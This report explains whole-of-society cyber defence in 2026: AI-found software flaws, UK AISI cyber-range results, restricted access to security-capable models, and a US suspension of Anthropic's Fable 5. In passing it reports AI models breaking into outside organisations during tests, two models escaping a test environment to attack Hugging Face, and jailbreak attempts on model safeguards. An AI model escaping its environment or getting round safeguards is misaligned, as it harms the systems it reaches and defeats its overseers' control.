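# Whole-of-society cyber defence: how AI developers share security tools and work with outside defenders

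## How a software flaw is found, attacked and fixed

Cyber defence is the work of keeping intruders out of computer systems, detecting them when they get in, and restoring the systems afterwards. Specialists have long done most of it. During 2026, governments, security firms and AI developers argued for whole-of-society cyber defence, in which the work is shared much more widely and software makers, small organisations and ordinary users each do a part. They argued for this in 2026 because frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, can now find weaknesses in software and work out how to attack them, which helps criminals and spies as well as defenders. AI developers have started giving outside defenders models, products, money and staff time, much of it for finding and fixing software flaws.

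### From mistake to patch

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Programmers introduce flaws without noticing, and a flaw can go undiscovered for years. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to attack a system. Many people can suspect that a piece of code is wrong, but far fewer can show what an attacker would gain from it.

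One example is a flaw in wolfSSL, a library (ready-made code that other programs build on) that handles encryption on billions of devices. wolfSSL is open source, so anyone can read its code. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic was scanning open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public, and the model found the flaw and built an exploit for it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on that work, the exploit would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital credentials a browser uses to check that a website really belongs to, say, a bank. Visitors to a fake site with a forged certificate would see nothing wrong.

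Triage is the work of checking that a reported flaw is real, new and serious before anyone spends time fixing it. Anthropic's staff, or one of the outside security firms it works with, reproduce the problem, reassess its severity and look for an existing fix. They then send a detailed report to the maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project. This checking matters because the model makes mistakes. Reviewers examined 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so more than a quarter were real but less severe than the model had rated them. Models now find so many flaws in open-source code that triage and repair have become the slow part of the process.

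The customary practice, called coordinated disclosure, is for the finder to tell the software's maker privately and publish the flaw after an agreed time. The convention is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw) if the maker produces one before the 90 days are up. The delay gives users time to update before attackers can read the details, and the deadline puts some pressure on a maker who would otherwise put off fixing the flaw. Anthropic reported that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found.

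The flaw also gets a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The wolfSSL flaw, which now has a patch, is CVE-2026-5194. A board directs the CVE Program, the MITRE Corporation maintains its infrastructure, and a hierarchy of "numbering authorities", many of them software makers, assigns the numbers. According to Radical Notion's *The CVE Lifecycle*, an authority first reserves a number while withholding the details, then publishes a description at disclosure, or rejects the entry if the flaw turns out to be invalid or a duplicate. If a maker has no numbering authority of its own and does not answer, the finder can apply to MITRE, which issues a number once it judges the claim unique and valid. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, offers in *What is CVE?* to help finders who cannot reach a vendor.

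A published flaw typically appears within an hour in the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST. NIST staff then add details such as a severity score, which can take longer. The score is a judgement about what an attacker could do with the flaw. Defenders also check lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), which record flaws that someone has used in real attacks. The US cyber agency CISA keeps one such list and the security company VulnCheck keeps another. Defenders have good reason to fix the flaws on these lists first.

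Every device that runs the faulty code stays vulnerable until someone installs the patch, and nobody will ever patch some devices. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, no longer issues patches for some older models that French supermarkets still use, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. The owner of such a device needs a compensating control, a protection other than a patch, such as disconnecting the device from the internet.

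### Why a published patch helps attackers

Security people sort flaws by whether a fix exists. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet. An n-day is a publicly known flaw that stays open wherever nobody has installed the fix. N-days are usually much easier to attack because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

To remove a flaw, the maker has to change the faulty code. Anyone can then compare the old version with the new one, and the lines that differ tend to reveal the mistake. Someone working from a patch knows that a flaw exists, roughly where it is, and often what it does, because the maker's notes describe the change, whereas someone hunting for a zero-day has to search the whole program without knowing whether there is anything to find. A patch therefore protects everyone who installs it but raises the danger for everyone else. Keeping quiet about the flaw does not help much,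 because anyone can still compare the two versions.

The patch window is the time between a fix's release and the first attacks on unpatched machines. It used to be fairly long, because comparing the old and new versions of the software was slow, tedious work for a specialist. Google's threat researchers, whose findings Hindustan Times reported in November 2026, say attackers now use AI for that work, and they found one system that went from reading fixes to attacking websites without human direction. After two flaws in a printer-management system were disclosed in August, security researchers also used AI to build working attacks within a day. This strains the convention of withholding a flaw's details for 45 days after a patch, which protects users only as long as attackers cannot easily work out the details from the patch.

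Official advice on patching has tightened to match. In May, India's cyber-security agency asked organisations to fix flaws that attackers were already using on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh conceded only the urgency of the advice is new.

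### What AI models can now do

Software tools have helped people look for flaws for decades, but AI models can now work as agents, carrying out a long series of steps by themselves, running programs and choosing each next step from the results. The model reads the software's code, guesses where a mistake might be, tests the guess on a running copy, and revises it if the test fails. If it produces a working exploit, there is little doubt that the flaw is real, and whoever does the triage can see what it would let an attacker do. The maintainer then doesn't have to work out whether a plausible report describes a real flaw, which is one of the worst parts of the job.

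The procedure is the same whoever runs it. A software company can use it on its own code before release and fix the flaws it finds, while an attacker can use it on the same code and keep the results. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (April 2026) advises defenders on this double use. It singles out Mythos Preview as the model that, by Anthropic's account, could go from zero-day to working exploit. Other frontier models at the time could find flaws but could not yet write the exploits automatically.

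By the autumn that gap had narrowed a good deal. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, runs FrontierCyber, a suite of challenges in which a model has to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model's success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" class. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

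Developers use refusals, filters and monitoring to limit misuse of their public models. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it, so it is outside the developer's control. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

### How the UK government measures it

AISI is a government body that has tested advanced models since 2023, often before their release. Its narrow cyber tasks each test a particular skill, such as analysing a program without its source code. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks that the model has to get through from beginning to end.

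The newest result, from 1 December 2026, comes from Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its defences. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route in, so a model has to find one that the designers did not know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth run lost to an unrelated infrastructure fault.

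The institute had spent five months on the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

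It is less clear how far this carries over to a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's own reservations. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The range ran automated protection software, but no security team was watching it. Some standard Windows protections were off for technical reasons, the patches dated from before September 2026, and the network was small, with none of the cloud services that most organisations now use. A configuration error also started the models further inside than the testers intended, though still without any login. The missing security team is probably the most important of these limitations, since a median run of 15 hours would give competent defenders a fair amount of time to notice something. Haigh also said the test is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security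 team, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves compromise some share of British company networks, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The institute regards its results as a minimum, because more money, better software around the model or a human helper could all improve them.

AISI measures the speed of progress by how quickly models' time horizons grow. Testers estimate how long each narrow task would take a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. It published this latest estimate in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Its November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight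 months, or slightly less than threefold growth in a year.

The true doubling time is probably even shorter than 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out after that estimate and were well above the trend. The estimate also allowed models only 2.5 million tokens (the units of text in which developers count a model's work) per task. In July, AISI repeated the exercise with 50 million tokens in *More compute, more capability*. The horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14, and the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper. That would shorten the 4.7-month doubling time to around three months, though this is only a rough conversion because the two fits do not cover the same set of models.

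*Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), from two British ministers, gave company leaders a figure of four months on 15 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That figure is still in circulation, but estimates from May and July have superseded it.

The narrow tasks are nearly too easy to measure further progress. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and by May Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The ranges stayed difficult for slightly longer. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that it could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", but within weeks a later version of the model did so in 3 of 10 attempts. When AISI published the Zero Energy result, it said it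 had no evidence of the acceleration slowing, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Only a year earlier, in December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had described progress as rapid because models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

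## What whole-of-society cyber defence means

Whole-of-society cyber defence divides the work among governments, companies, software makers, AI developers, small organisations and users. As AI models' test results improved in the summer of 2026, the cyber agencies of five allied governments called for something like this approach in June, and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, including the leading AI developers, did the same in August.

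### The agencies' statement and the open letter

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which share intelligence with one another. On 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) warned in *The AI Shift in Cyber Risk* that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations within months rather than years. They called for a "whole-of-organization and whole-of-society response".

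The agencies wrote little about what society as a whole should do. Their passage on the subject is about boards and executives, who should treat cyber risk as a core business risk and make sure their protections would work in a real incident. They mostly advise leaders of single organisations to cut unnecessary access and outside connections, patch faster, deal with old systems that no longer get updates, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that none of this is new. Beyond single organisations, they mainly want secure-by-design, the practice of building security into a product from the start, to become standard, and they ask leaders across industry, including vendors, to work together.

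*A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter published on OpenAI's website on 27 August, is much more specific about who should do what. Its signatories wrote of a "collective response" and did not use the phrase "whole-of-society". The letter rests on three principles: existing security is not good enough, more defenders need AI models that can do security work, and the response has to be global because cyber capabilities are advancing everywhere. The signatories then gave tasks to four groups.

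- Every organisation should make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses, check that the fixes work, and raise its standards for what it buys, builds and deploys, including code that AI wrote. It should use cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. Where a patch would disrupt an essential service, it should put a compensating control in place and test it.
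- Cybersecurity companies and their technology partners should keep testing defences against the newest AI capabilities, help operators of critical infrastructure to install tools and verify fixes, and work with equipment makers on patches and interim guidance. They should share what they know about attackers. They should also measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how fast they contain attacks and whether the fixes work.
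- Governments should coordinate defence at local, national and international levels and pay for it, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. They should speed up trusted access, which gives verified defenders a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. Hospitals, water utilities and local governments should get AI tools, authorised testing and practical help. Governments should also "impose costs on attackers".
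- Frontier AI companies should provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, above all to poorly resourced defenders of critical infrastructure. They should make it possible to trace what AI agents do and who is behind them, invest in authorised testing and private disclosure of flaws, and share tools and threat assessments with governments, security firms and open-source maintainers.

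Kumari wrote in *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different* that earlier calls had largely lacked such a plan for each group. This plan still gives individual users no role and has no separate entry for software makers, whose duties fall under "every organisation" and "technology partners". The agencies, by contrast, had put secure-by-design at the top of their core principles. OpenAI later let more organisations apply to join the list.

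### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "whole-of-society" resembles earlier terms from the security policy of the 1990s and 2000s. After the international failures in the Balkans, officials began to talk of "whole-of-government" work, meaning that diplomats, soldiers and aid departments should work together. That idea was soon too narrow for cyber security, because private companies make nearly all the software and often own the power stations and networks that attackers target. Governments therefore began to speak of the whole nation or the whole society, but they have never agreed on a definition.

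Public health adopted the same language. WHO (2009) published *Whole-of-society pandemic readiness*, guidelines for influenza planning in companies, public bodies and essential services outside health care. Planners reasoned that governments could not cope with a severe pandemic alone. Many countries, with the notable exception of Taiwan, had still not put this approach into practice when COVID-19 arrived, so the precedent for cyber defence is not altogether encouraging.

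The British government brought the whole-of-society approach into security policy in March 2021, in a review that wanted individuals, businesses and organisations all to play a part in resilience. The business group Resilience First (2021) welcomed the goal but asked whether it was attainable. The UK government's *National Cyber Strategy 2022* then called a whole-of-society approach "central to our strategy". Ministers promised to shift as much of the security burden as possible from citizens to manufacturers, retailers, service providers and the public sector, though citizens would still have to look after their own devices and data. They also set up an advisory board of senior people from business and charities. UK government officials conceded that there was "more work to do to make this a reality", and CircleID (2022) wrote that the approach sounded good on paper but its meaning was unclear.

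Other governments have used the phrase in related ways. Canada's Department of National Defence (2025) applied it to hybrid threats, hostile acts that fall short of open war, and described the approach as a partnership between state and society that goes beyond federal agencies. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity planning keeps moving toward whole-of-society models* describes national cyber strategies that now cover health care, energy, transport and finance.

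The involvement of AI developers is new in 2026. In the older documents, a government drew up the plan and invited everyone else to join. In the August letter, companies instead wrote the list of tasks, including those for governments.

### Neighbouring ideas

Whole-of-society cyber defence includes public-private partnerships and threat-intelligence sharing, but it also has to reach organisations that would never be members of such partnerships. A public-private partnership is an arrangement between a government and particular companies, such as the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the US agency CISA works with industry. These partnerships often exist to share threat intelligence, which means that members tell one another about attackers, their methods and recent incidents. For example, CISA and its partners wrote a playbook that explains how AI companies can voluntarily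 share incident information and what the agency may then do with it. But a small utility with no security staff gains little from a bulletin on attackers' methods, because nobody there can act on it.

In collective defence, allied states agree to help one another against specific attacks by pooling intelligence, lending specialists or even blocking hostile traffic that crosses their territory. NATO runs large exercises to practise this. The August signatories also used the word "collective", but they did not promise to help one another.

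Secure-by-design moves the burden of security to software makers, which is in some tension with asking the whole of society to do more. If products were secure when they shipped, hospitals and households would have less to do, so a call for everyone to do more can look like an excuse for the makers. The British strategy and the Five Eyes statement try to avoid this by asking more of both manufacturers and users. Toby Murray, who researches secure software at the University of Melbourne, argues that the next generation of software must be built securely because flaws are now cheap to find. In *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, he still gives today's defenders a good deal to do, as they will be running current software for years.

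### The argument for sharing the work

The case for whole-of-society cyber defence starts from organisations' shared software and suppliers. In 2020 attackers, whom Britain and the US later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, inserted malicious code into an update for Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product. According to the UK government, the compromise affected 18,000 organisations worldwide. Customers who followed standard advice and installed the update promptly let the attackers in. In early 2021 attackers working for the Chinese state broke into servers running Microsoft's email software, affecting more than a quarter of a million servers by Britain's count.

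Economists call this interdependent security, Heal and Kunreuther's term for situations in which one party's safety depends on what others do as well as on its own precautions. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security (2017)* applies the idea to computer networks, power grids, epidemics and airline security. Interdependence leads to too little spending on protection. Suppose a repair costs a company $50,000 and would save it $30,000 in expected losses, and save its customers and partners another $40,000. The repair is worth making because it prevents $70,000 of expected losses, but a company that considers only its own losses will not make it. In general, if the repair costs *c*, saves the company *b* and saves others *s*, a worthwhile repair goes undone whenever *b* < *c* < *b* + *s*.

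Companies can also free-ride on the security spending of others, whose precautions protect them anyway. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game (2013)* explains that most research on this compares the Nash equilibrium, in which each organisation does what is best for itself given what the rest do, with the level of effort that would be best for all of them together. Effort at the equilibrium is usually too low.

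This supports intervention, but not yet a duty to help. The remedies in that literature are taxes, penalties, insurance and liability for the damage that others suffer, and all of them work by making the organisation pay. They suit a company that could afford the repair and prefers not to make it, but a fine on a town utility with no security staff mostly leaves the utility with less money. A duty to help depends on a further premise, that the weakest organisations cannot pay. The signatories supply this premise when they describe critical-infrastructure teams as historically under-resourced. It also appears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, which gathered the judgements of 272 experts. One of them wrote that those who can scale their defences as fast as the attackers "stand some chance, but the average person in society will not". That opinion is plausible,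 but it comes from a single anonymous expert.

Who should help is a separate question. A bank has a selfish reason to pay for the security of a software library that its own systems use, but hardly any to pay for the security of a water plant three states away. The signatories' better argument is that sharing a fix costs little once somebody has found and verified it, so one organisation's work can protect many. Where neither reason applies, taxpayers probably have to pay.

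Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing security to vaccination, which protects other people as well as the person vaccinated. Markets undersupply both, they argue, so government coordination is economically necessary. They want a national "Cyber Public Health System" to collect data, standardise measurement and coordinate responses. The US needs one, they say, because nobody knows how many data breaches happened there last year, how many security professionals work in the country, or which protective measures reduce risk across a whole population. If so, the organisers of a whole-of-society defence would have trouble telling whether it was working.

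Unlike a vaccination, which also protects the neighbours, a published patch helps attackers against everyone who has not installed it. Publishing more patches faster therefore puts organisations that cannot keep up at greater risk, unless somebody helps them install the patches. This is probably the most pressing reason to give weak organisations hands-on help as well as information.

### A water plant and a software library

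An imaginary town of a few thousand people has a water plant with two operators, a part-time IT contractor and fifteen-year-old control equipment. An AI model could probably list the plant's weaknesses in an afternoon, but fixing them would be slow. In *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI's Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (Alger, 2026), a collection of reactions to the letter, John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo called the pace of repair in industrial systems "glacial". Staff have to schedule downtime and coordinate changes between devices, and a device that fails to restart can be very expensive.

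Under the August letter, the plant would repair what it can and protect the rest with compensating controls. A security company would send someone to help, a government would pay, and an AI company would supply a model and training. All of this would be useful, but the most valuable step may well be to disconnect the control equipment from the internet, if it is connected. That is one of the first practical actions on the agencies' list, and it requires no AI.

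The argument from shared systems applies only partly to this plant. An attack on it could badly hurt the town's residents but would rarely spread to other organisations' computers. However, many other towns may run the same controller and could reuse a workaround that one of them has tested. The main reasons to help the plant are its lack of money and the harm an attack could do to residents.

A software library that two volunteers maintain in their evenings poses a different problem. Shared risk is greatest for libraries such as wolfSSL, which is used in billions of devices. So is free riding, because companies that build on a library benefit from every repair whether or not they contribute. But the volunteers can do little of what the signatories want from "every organisation", because they have no executives to make security a priority and no budget. Open-source maintainers appear in the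 letter once, at the end of a list of people with whom AI companies should share tools and assessments.

Outside help can also harm open-source projects. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source (2026)* compares the flood of AI-generated contributions to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker swamps a system with more requests than it can answer. The contributions arrive at the scale of a whole platform, but maintainers have to deal with them one pull request (a proposed change to the code) at a time. Projects protect themselves by limiting how outsiders can take part, which saves time now but keeps out newcomers they will need later. The paper proposes that platforms that benefit from this activity should help rebuild the means of judging whom to trust. Similarly, a company that sends two volunteers fifty unchecked flaw reports adds to their work, while one that sends a confirmed flaw with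 a tested patch does some of that work for them.

The two examples overlap if the plant's controller contains the library. A volunteer then has to accept the fix, the controller's manufacturer has to build it into an update, and the town has to install that update during planned downtime. The plant stays exposed if any of them fails to act, which is a strong argument for whole-of-society defence.

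### Objections and replies

Critics worry that when everyone is responsible, nobody has to answer for a failure. In Alger's collection, Gallagher suspected that the letter was partly an attempt to shift liability in advance from AI developers to the organisations that attackers will hit. One reply is that shared work can still be clearly divided. The August signatories gave each group its own tasks, and the Five Eyes agencies made boards responsible for their own organisations. An expert in the 272-person study offered a workable rule, that responsibility should rest with those who control a system and can repair it.

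Tasks set out in a letter are not binding, though, unless law or contract attaches consequences to them. The 2013 paper on interdependent security describes a "due care" standard, under which an organisation pays a penalty after an incident only if it had spent less on security than a set threshold. Britain has been moving towards legal duties. The UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* describes a bill that would require essential services, including suppliers of drinking water, to take appropriate and proportionate measures. In the US, the letter itself may have some legal effect. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review read it as a sign that the "reasonable safeguards" the law expects now keep changing, and they expect more class actions over breaches. That would demand more of companies that suffer attacks but affect the companies that build the models much less, so Gallagher's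 suspicion has some merit.

The signatories also set no deadlines and pledged no money. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that they named no sums, even while asking for "significant funding". Gallagher doubted that industrial operators could improve much within a few months without concrete plans and a budget. The lack of funding details is understandable, since more than 100 organisations could hardly have agreed in an open letter on who pays what, and a $1 billion commitment did follow. The lack of any means of checking progress is harder to excuse. The signatories proposed sensible measures for security companies, but nobody committed to collecting or publishing the figures.

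Chris Hughes of Noma Security pointed out, also in Alger's article, that many of the letter's signatories are cloud providers, AI labs and security vendors, who earn more when customers spend more on security. Gallagher compared the AI companies to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". By then, Anthropic had found that its models had got into three outside organisations during tests, and two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in mid-July and attacked Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. Hugging Face signed the letter despite the attack.

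The signatories may be right about the danger despite their commercial interest, since the Five Eyes agencies, which have no models to sell, had described much the same danger two months earlier. Some in the industry doubt that restraint by the signatories would help for long. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, took the letter as an admission that safeguards on models will not protect the rest of the internet, because comparable models will soon be widely available. But restraint could at least lengthen the head start, the time during which defenders have better AI tools than attackers. The signatories asked AI companies for "responsible model access" but did not ask them to slow down, or ask governments to regulate anyone. Hughes thinks that calls to action will not change how businesses behave, and that change will take market and regulatory incentives or a run of serious incidents. The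 signatories' commercial interest is therefore a reason to examine closely which remedies they chose and which they left out.

Many security people think basic practice matters more than AI tools. Murray compares buying AI before fixing the fundamentals to setting a robot guard dog to watch an unlocked door. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security made a similar point about companies that worry about attacks on their AI models before securing identity, access and configuration. The Five Eyes agencies wrote that success "will not come from having the most tools".

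The signatories would mostly agree, since much of their advice to every organisation is basic, such as reducing permissions, strengthening access controls and fixing the worst weaknesses first. They would add that AI can do some of this work, and Murray accepts this, citing mapping an organisation's systems and checking patches as examples. They still disagree about what to spend money on first. Murray's order looks right for a small utility that has no list of its own machines, because a tool that finds more flaws is of little use to people who cannot fix the ones they already know about. A large bank with its inventory and patching in good order has much less reason to delay adopting such a tool.

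## Restricted model releases and verified access for defenders

A large bank can buy an ordinary subscription to use AI on its own systems, but it needs the developer's approval for the models and settings most useful for security work. Anthropic and OpenAI began giving this approval in 2026, and they do so in four ways.

- The developer can invite a closed group of partners to use a model that it keeps from everyone else. It picks organisations whose software many others depend on, and checks their security before letting them in. Anthropic's Project Glasswing started like this.
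- It can verify an account. A person or company proves who they are and describes their work, and the developer's models then refuse fewer of their requests. The developer usually keeps records of what they ask.
- It can train a separate cyber model, as OpenAI does, that is better at security work and more willing to do it. Only organisations that pass stricter checks can use it.
- It can let a security vendor build the model into a product or service. The developer checks the vendor, and the vendor's customers get the results without direct access to the model.

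In all four cases, the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and defenders send it requests over the internet. The developer can therefore watch for misuse and cut off accounts, which nobody can do with an open-weight model.

### Why developers check the person as well as the request

The wording of a request rarely shows whether a defender wrote it. OpenAI's example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which either a programmer or a criminal could type.

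Developers mostly deal with this ambiguity through filters. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the exchange and block the model's answer when they detect a potentially harmful cyber task. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic also sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attackers and makes it likely that someone who slightly tricks the classifier will still get nothing dangerous out of the model, but it also blocks more legitimate work.

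Suppose a filter handles 100,000 security requests, of which 100 come from attackers. If it blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 20% of everyone else's, it stops 99 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, or about 200 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Loosening the filter for everyone would help honest users but let more attackers through. Developers can instead check identities and loosen it only for verified users. Attackers are presumably much rarer among people who have shown a passport and described their job, so a looser filter does less damage there, provided the checks keep most impostors out.

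Policy researchers had already worked out the general idea. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, called it differential access, which means shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. It proposed promoting access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access by default to the most dangerous, while still giving defenders priority for those. Public models, verified accounts and Project Glasswing fit these three approaches fairly well.

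### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Axios had reported that Anthropic privately warned senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners that build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on, so that they could fix their own code before other companies had similar models. It also provided credits to pay for running the model and donated money to open-source security work. Anthropic reported that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within a month.

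Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter reported that CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, was not among the first 40 or so organisations with access, although an Anthropic official had said that the company briefed the agency before the release.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many worked in power, water, health care, communications or hardware, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

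Choosing partners by how many people depend on their code makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with a few fixes. But it leaves out a small town's water plant, whose failure would harm a few thousand people, so any help for the plant has to come from elsewhere. The programme had also admitted only about 200 of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected would need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

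On 9 June the partners got an upgraded model, Claude Mythos 5. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was released at the start of September, still only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Since 6 October, organisations and individuals have been able to apply for Mythos models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, so joining Glasswing is no longer the only way to get access.

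### How these models reached the public

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models like Mythos Preview, and on 2 June it said it had still not developed them. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

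Anthropic had been preparing for the change in the month before the launch. It had moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards. It had also brought in testers from the US government, AISI and private organisations, who spent thousands of hours trying to get round the safeguards. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour at once. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also began to keep customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it could look for jailbreaks afterwards.

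On 2 June, Anthropic was still looking for safeguards "both strong and precise enough". It later released Fable 5 with strong but imprecise safeguards and a larger safety margin than in any of its earlier releases. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that this might affect some legitimate security work. When Fable 5's classifiers block a cyber request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers it instead.

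The caution was reasonable. In a test reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Models at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write exploits for them without human guidance. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. In tests with jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse, about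 one in twelve. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when an account looks risky.

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September but at first limited its use for advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It also began monitoring every task in which Astra uses tools for harmful actions that nobody asked for (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI admitted that Astra's written reasoning, which is part of what its monitors read, was less revealing than its predecessor's.

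Both companies publicly released a model that they believed would be dangerous without safeguards, and both relied on blocking or refusing much of what security staff ask for.

### The June suspension

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, Anthropic received a US export control directive. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 wherever they lived, including those who worked for Anthropic. The order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic's other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and told companies to consider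 whether they need a way to check the nationality of their AI users.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later learned that the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had unlocked nothing unique to Mythos. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the test.

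Many security professionals took Anthropic's side in an open letter, covered by Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They too listed other models that could do what Fable 5 had done, and they mentioned that security people had joked about its strict safeguards on launch day. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, argued that shutting off the best American models was foolish because defenders were racing to fix flaws while Chinese attackers collected them.

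The government has a narrower defence. On 12 June it had a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a very capable model, and it could not yet know how broadly the technique would work. Taking a product off the market for two weeks does much less harm than leaving a serious jailbreak open. But this is a better argument for a short pause for testing than for a ban based on nationality, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

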